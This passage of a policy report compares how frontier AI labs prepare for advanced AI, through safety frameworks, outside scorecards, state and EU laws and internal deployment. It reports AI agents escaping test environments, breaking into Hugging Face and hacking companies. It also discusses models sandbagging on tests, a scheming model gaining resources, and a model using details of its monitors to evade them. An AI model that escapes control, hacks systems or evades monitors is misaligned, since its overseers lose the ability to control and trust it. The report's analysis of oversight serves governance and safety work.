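In the same month, Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist to study what comes after AGI. The subjects included the path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness and the effects on society. The lab has teams for ethics, governance and public engagement alongside its technical safety staff.

Google's progress report summarizes two papers on economic and social questions. The first, from September 2025, examines what might happen when AI agents trade with one another too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise directly. Its proposals include identifiers for agents, so that people can tell which agent did what, and closed test environments that keep failures from spreading.

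The second paper, from December 2025, considers the possibility that AGI might arrive as a network of specialized agents rather than a single model. Together, the agents might do things none of them could do alone. For example, one could design an experiment, another write the software, and a third buy the equipment. The researchers propose controlled markets for agents, oversight of their collective behaviour, and "circuit breakers" that stop activity when something goes wrong, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too quickly.

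This seriously challenges Google's own framework, which sets thresholds for individual models, although testers may add tools. Ten agents could each stay below a threshold while the group exceeded it. The researchers' remedies also need someone to run the market and enforce its rules. A lab could do that for agents on its own platform, but not for a network that included other companies' agents.

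This kind of work could reach Alphabet's directors through the AGI Futures Council. The council's subjects include technical safety, spreading the benefits of AGI widely, and agreeing on international standards. It has no stated power over releases.

### Delayed and restricted releases

Google changed at least one major release in 2026 because of safety concerns. On September 30, it temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The first users were security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They received Argon without its cyber safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz,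 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

A limited release gives defenders time to repair flaws before more people can look for them. It also fits the framework, which treats a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one. But that does not prove that the framework made Google limit the release, since a company might do the same out of ordinary caution or to attract security customers. The framework also allows Google to skip the full capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. Four weeks after announcing Argon, Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) called Google's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

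An earlier delay had more to do with quality. Google missed its June 2026 target for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was trying to fix weak coding skills. Current and former employees also blamed layers of management and overlapping projects, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Google was also working with the US government on pre-release testing, so safety checks may have caused some of the delay. But the reported causes were mainly commercial and organisational, and layers of approval can delay a model without making it safer.

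### Late and thin safety reports

Google's most criticized release was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025 without a model card, Google's counterpart to a system card. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering their safety tests, limitations and effects on society. Fortune (2025) concluded that this promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

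Google answered that the model was an experimental release and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short model card, which outside experts criticized for lacking detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments from an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

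The complaint was mainly about publishing the test results, rather than about testing the model. The "experimental" label is also a weak excuse for the delay, because people could already use the model and the label did not limit what they could do with it.

Google has since released a report with Gemini 3 on how it tested the model against the framework's thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the possibility that the model recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms on them. It also has sections on the 2025 paper's two lines of defence, which are alignment and controlling a model that might misbehave.

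In the Argon report, Google concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating parts of the work with people still involved. METR's finding about Anthropic a month later was very different. Google may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic, or it may be measuring something else. An outside inspection like METR's could help determine which explanation is right.

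## Outside scorecards of the labs' preparation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each measure their progress and safety differently, so their reports are hard to compare. Several outside groups have tried to solve this by asking the same questions about every company. They give low marks even to the top companies, but how much a low mark means depends on who gave it and what information they had access to.

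### What experts wanted in 2023

GovAI set an early standard for judging the labs. In 2023 it sent a survey to 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, report how strongly these experts agreed with 50 statements about what the labs should do. Seven statements won the agreement of 98% of those who answered. Five of the seven also had the highest average scores:

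- assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- commissioning third-party audits of models before deployment;
- restricting who can use a powerful model and how;
- commissioning outside red teams.

The other two were reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it and monitoring how people use deployed systems.

For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed and only 4.6% disagreed. The statement with the most disagreement, at 16.2%, was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. Lab employees agreed more strongly than the other respondents, averaging 1.54 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. This makes it hard for a lab to dismiss the list as the ideas of outsiders.

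GovAI chose the survey's participants for their expertise and availability, not at random. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI as their employer. The statements were also general enough to hide disagreement. For example, a person could agree that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" without saying how dangerous is sufficient, or whether a lab should still pause if its rivals don't. The labs have since argued about both questions.

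The experts ranked treating internal deployment as carefully as a public release 45th out of 50 by average score, although most respondents still supported it. Their priorities also look different after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The grading has four stages:

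1. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of it comes from company documents, research papers and news reports. For the July edition they stopped collecting on June 3.
2. They send each company a survey of 35 questions to fill gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.
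3. Seven outside experts read the evidence in the areas they know and give each company a letter grade for each area. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
4. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. These three companies scored well above the rest, but no company earned an overall grade of B or higher in either of the last two editions.

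Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded OpenAI on governance and one had given it a full letter grade higher, its governance score would have risen by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, enough for a C+. The institute had also added an expert and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so part of any change since December may come from changes in the grading.

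The experts noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, an experiment that compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the AI. Almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause, and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

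### The lowest grades, for existential safety

Existential safety is the area closest to AGI readiness. The experts judge whether a company has a credible plan for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute wants a technical plan for keeping such systems under control, clear criteria for halting development, and arrangements to stop insiders from using the systems to seize political power. It also considers how the company monitors its models internally, what safety research it publishes and how it helps outside researchers.

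Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. On the institute's scale, a D means vague or incomplete plans and an F means no credible strategy. The staff found no explicit strategy from any of the nine explaining how it would keep AGI aligned or under control, and no published numerical limit on the risk of losing control. Publishing a limit is a very demanding test because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one, but only an A requires quantitative safeguards.

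The three leading companies avoided failing grades because of their research. The institute counted safety publications relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba four and the others none. But a company can publish good work on detecting deception in a model without planning what it would do if it found deception in its best-selling product. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety comes closer to a plan than most, but it mainly sets out a research agenda, and it cannot bind Alphabet to follow that agenda. The low grades therefore seem fair, even if the research is good.

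Some of the experts' technical criticism goes beyond the evidence. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". This is true of a tool that only produces a report, but Anthropic's main monitoring system can block an agent's action before it happens, so it does prevent some harm when it recognizes the danger. Another expert pointed out that alignment alone would not be enough, since some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides linked to chatbots, may come from models that go along with their users too readily.

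No company scored above a D in this area in the December 2025 edition, The Independent reported. The best grade therefore rose slightly in the later edition, even though the experts complained in it about broken pause promises. They may have given more weight to research and monitoring, or the rise may be noise.

### Scoring the safety frameworks line by line

SaferAI, a French nonprofit specializing in risk management, examines fewer documents in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers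 published the score, their reasons and suggestions for improvement for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, in every area it covers. The company could state a number of deaths for biological weapons and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario in words. A framework scores 0% if it ignores the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a decent answer with important gaps. The higher marks are 75%, 90% and 100%.

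No company got even 25% for defining its risk tolerance. A company that promised only to keep risks "acceptable" would score very little, because nobody could tell when it had broken the promise. A company that accepted at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of its model causing a billion-dollar cyberattack, and set similar limits for its other risks, would score much higher. OpenAI gives figures for the size of a severe harm in its framework, but doesn't specify how likely such harm may be before it has to act.

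Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues considered risk analysis the weakest part, and no company scored above 28% on it. Companies listed and tested for risks they already knew about, but scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding others. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

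The scores overstate the companies' shortcomings, because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. Some companies also had different aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the documents without scoring them, notes that Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields and do not focus only on catastrophes. But these differences are a weaker excuse for not adopting what other AI companies already do. In Stelling and colleagues' study, a company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

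The study has dated quickly, because it scored Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

### The case for internal audit

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. A company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

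An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works. The GovAI survey defines it as a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The idea ranked 36th by average score, well behind outside audits of models, though respondents still favoured it on balance.

At OpenAI, for example, an internal audit team could review the records of a past release, repeat some of the tests, and check whether staff had delayed classifying a model as dangerous until its safeguards were ready. It would then report to the board's Safety and Security Committee without going through Altman, and it would not recommend or approve releases. At Google, an auditor could start by finding out which body had accepted the safety case for each Gemini model.

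Internal auditors would avoid some of the problems METR had at Anthropic. A company doesn't need to hide trade secrets from its own employees, and a permanent team has time to follow a problem from one model to the next. But their findings would normally stay private, and the company would still pay their salaries. They could inform a board better without giving the public more reason to trust the company.

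Some companies have a similar role. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also helps decide whether a model goes ahead, so he would be a poor choice to audit that decision. The Future of Life Institute has urged Google DeepMind to appoint a risk executive and arrange independent audits, and Meta to create a way to audit its framework. Outside audits may come sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

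### Companies outside the leading three

Scorecards are most useful for companies that publish little about how they prepare.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 index | Existential safety, July 2026 index | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
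| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No framework |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. It added loss of control to its framework and promised to regularly assess the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but it also removed its firmest rules. The old framework required staff to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold and not to release one that reached the high threshold. The new one requires them to continue in both cases, with mitigations. Whether the framework improved therefore depends on whether it is judged by the topics it covers or by when it would make Meta stop.

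xAI, the maker of Grok, fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no testing of whether its models can automate AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also failed it on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. Stelling and colleagues describe a revealing sequence. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025 and released Grok 4 in July. The model's results on cyber tests were above the draft's threshold. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its test results.

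Microsoft and Amazon do not appear in the index, which concentrates on companies that have released the most capable models. The SaferAI study gave them the same total score but different scores for identifying and treating risks. Microsoft scored 28% for describing how it would treat known risks, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI, but 7% for describing how it would identify new ones, the joint lowest score. Amazon was a little more even, with 23% for treating risks and 11% for identifying them.

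The Chinese developers are harder to judge by the same standard. None of the three in the index has published a safety framework. Z.ai, then Zhipu AI, promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never did. Chinese companies do face binding rules, including security assessments before launch, so they have less need to win trust with voluntary documents. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. One expert called leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity".

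The three labs differ. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished strategy for existential risk, keeps records of internal model use for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs in real time. Alibaba did better on safety benchmarks than the experts expected, and they credited it with being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek gave the experts almost nothing to assess beyond its models, though it releases these openly, along with intermediate versions from training that outside researchers can study.

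### Grading documents instead of conduct

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues have a similar problem. They score whether a framework describes a process, so a company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

On whistleblowing, a company's conduct can differ greatly from its written policy. The institute scored each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy bans retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The experts lowered Meta's governance grade because the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it. Someone deciding whether to report a danger at Meta would probably pay more attention to that case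 than to the policy.

The July index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests. In the same month, OpenAI's models escaped from one of those tests. The experts' comments were a better guide than the grade because the experts were rightly worried about OpenAI's internal use of its models. They noted that outside testing finished only after staff had been using a model widely, and recommended evaluating the risks of internal use beforehand. This would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

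Even the labs' own documents are easy to misread. In its December 2025 evidence, the Future of Life Institute still listed a pause commitment from an old version of Google's framework, although Google had removed the sentence in September. It also said that OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained a commitment to pause, but in July 2026 it presented the same framework as a step back from an earlier one. So some of the retreat the institute reported in 2026 had already happened when it published the previous grades.

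Graders can also rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project that also counted research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither result is wrong, but a company could quote whichever it preferred.

### Who the graders are

The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of its experts share that concern, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI for years, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Two of the indicators used as evidence reflect the institute's own preferences. One records whether a company has endorsed a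 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and the other records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company with good safety practices could do badly on both.

These views matter most where the experts have the most discretion, as in existential safety. An expert who thinks the danger is remote would probably give higher grades there. The institute keeps individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts agreed or one harsh grader lowered the average. It does publish the evidence, so a reader who distrusts the grades can look up what each company has promised.

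SaferAI's results offer some support, since they also rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest. But the two scorecards are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third in its study with 24%.

### The price of disclosure

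A company that reveals more gives graders more to criticize. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and the experts then criticized the timing of those tests. A rival that tested just as late but did not disclose it would have avoided that criticism.

Companies can also lose points by withholding information. The institute gave zero points on whistleblowing policies wherever it found no information, and the most secretive companies have the worst grades overall. On balance, the index rewards disclosure, but a company may still score better by leaving out a particular embarrassing fact, even though the public needs to know facts of that kind.

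Testing the models directly avoids part of this problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on December 2 that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can't improve its results on such a tracker by rewriting a policy, but the results don't show who has the power to stop a release or how a company uses models it hasn't released. Answering those questions requires access to the company, as METR had at Anthropic.

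For people choosing an AI supplier, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly treats the index as a guide to how a company governs itself, not as a certificate that its models are safe to use.

### How companies have responded

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models. Its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. That warning about concentrated power is reasonable, but customers can also remove safety controls, and openness does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Mistral promised one in Seoul, and Meta wrote one while releasing open models.

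Other companies have mainly either answered the survey or ignored it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed the companies cared. The participation figures support a more modest claim than his. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the December 2025 edition. The total was still five in July 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

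Tegmark gave no example of a safeguard that a company had adopted because of its grade. Public grades could plausibly have some effect, since companies care about their reputation with regulators and with the researchers they want to hire. But while the institute was publishing its first four editions, the four highest-ranked companies all weakened their promises to pause, the change its experts most wanted to prevent. Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks in the first half of 2026, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union probably explain the timing better than the grades do.

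## Laws that turn voluntary preparation into a duty

Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. It was the first American law written specifically for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* counted three state laws on frontier developers.

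SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state agency to oversee development. SB 53 requires a company to publish a description of its own precautions and act on it.

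### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

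| Duty | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security of model weights, internal use | Publish and follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Before or at the release of a new model |
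| Internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | To the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Incident report | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A system card can serve as the transparency report, so for most frontier labs the law makes an existing practice compulsory. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which it could not easily do again under the law. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a lab would struggle to claim that exemption for a product open to the public.

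SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That is about a millionth of what Anthropic was worth in 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model. A public lawsuit accusing a lab of ignoring its own safety rules might influence it more, but only California's Attorney General can bring one. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but the group could not ask a court for penalties. OpenAI denied the claim, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*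 (2026) reported.

### The judgements left to the company

Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe its capability thresholds, but the company decides where to set them. The company also chooses its safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. It must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum for how often assessors test a model or how much they can see. State officials don't approve the framework and can't use SB 53 to stop a release.

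Requiring labs to follow their own frameworks can also discourage firm promises. Suppose one lab promises to halt development at a certain threshold and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both reach the threshold and continue development, California can fine only the lab that made the stronger promise. A company can also withdraw a promise by publishing the change and its reasons, and no one has to accept those reasons. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its unconditional promise to pause, as the company did two months after the law took effect.

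OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for the new legal rules. If only that document counts under SB 53, breaking the promise would not in itself violate the law.

### Where the European code and New York's act differ

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with sales of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market, a power California lacks under SB 53.

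A Californian summary covers the risks a company found in its internal use of a model, but the code also requires signatories to explain what the model was used for. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the requirement to describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

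New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to SB 53. Its main definitions match California's in several respects, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect in January 2027.

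CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these laws as converging on the idea that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A common approach makes compliance cheaper, but it also gives the laws the same weakness. A regulator that mainly checks whether a company followed its plan can do little if the plan was poor.

### Why internal deployment is the hard case

SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it makes the model available to someone outside the company. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers therefore does not have to publish a report on it. The lab's framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the lab must send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. But these summaries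 are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

A well-funded lab that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would also escape most of the duties, because its revenue would be below the $500 million threshold.

The rules on incidents also fit internal accidents badly. Under California's rule, a lab does not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft leads to death or injury. The European code asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. It is also unclear whether California's rule covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The best argument that it did relies on a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The clause applies only outside tests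 designed to provoke deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their honesty, so the clause could apply, but the company could argue that the risk was not materially greater.

Apollo Research had described the general problem more than a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper warned that companies might release fewer of their best systems because using them internally to speed up research would be worth more than selling them. It focused on two dangers. A scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could work on its own successors and gain access to more and more of the company's resources. A company could also use a rapid internal advance to gather economic and political power before governments noticed.

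Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that in most cases a court could read "deploy" to include internal use. California's definition rules out that reading for its transparency reports. They also looked at industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators set limits on access and use long before anything reaches a customer. They wanted AI companies to adopt similar rules:

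- test for scheming before internal use;
- decide which staff may use the most capable systems, and for what;
- set up one team to monitor internal use and a separate board to oversee decisions about it;
- give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins;
- plan with governments for emergencies.

These recommendations were addressed to companies, which could ignore them. They also leave open what a regulator should ask for. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies the information companies should disclose about internal models. They propose questions in four areas:

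- **Capabilities:** how well do internal models do on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to them?
- **Use:** for how long do the models work without human direction, and what share of the changes to the company's training process does an expert review?
- **Safeguards:** have staff tried to make a model fool its monitors?
- **Governance:** who has access, and which uses does the company forbid?

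Unlike Stix and colleagues, they include models that are also sold to the public if the company uses them for sensitive work such as training other models. This is sensible, because customers' experience of a model does not show what it might do with access to a lab's training code.

Publishing the answers could also do harm. A rival that learned a lab had moved most of its computing power to internal research might hurry to do the same, and a misaligned model could use a detailed description of its monitors to avoid them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Outside access has already been useful. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

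Two GovAI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, thought the situation inside labs was already unsafe. At a briefing in September 2026, Chan said that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that labs often had not switched on their safeguards. He did not connect this to a particular incident, but *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) collects company admissions that support his claims. OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

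Testers can remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, but that is no reason to switch off monitoring, which need not weaken the model. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable", so even a regulator with full access might not find out quickly what had happened.

### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders about a danger in an internal model. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

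The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the practices that make AI dangerous were not yet illegal. They asked companies to support open criticism and stop using agreements that forbid criticism of their risks. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

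SB 53 protects staff who have reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can take their concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it.

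If an engineer shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order protection for her while the case continues.

However, SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, and it bans only contracts that block reports to the authorities or within the company. A lab could still ask departing staff not to criticize it in public, the practice that caused the scandal in 2024.

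### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He used laws older and more general than SB 53, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 provides only for fines, which may help explain why he chose other laws.

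California's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If this is true, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's reports did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents. However, the two totals may not count the same kinds of event, and no court has examined them yet.

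OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. Other labs' failures may be relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but they do not rebut the charge that it misled people. Pennsylvania has joined 14 other states in demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

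Bonta is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would pay $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. A lawsuit like this starts only after something has gone wrong and may take years, so it can punish a lab for one decision without giving anyone the power to overrule the next one in time.

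### Three federal proposals

As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would give the federal government that power. None is law. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could overrule a lab |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
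| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a company would need before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and issue emergency orders to halt |

What happens by default matters as much as the government's power to intervene. MONITOR makes a lab wait for government approval, while FRONTIER requires officials to decide to step in, which they may find harder to justify without binding standards.

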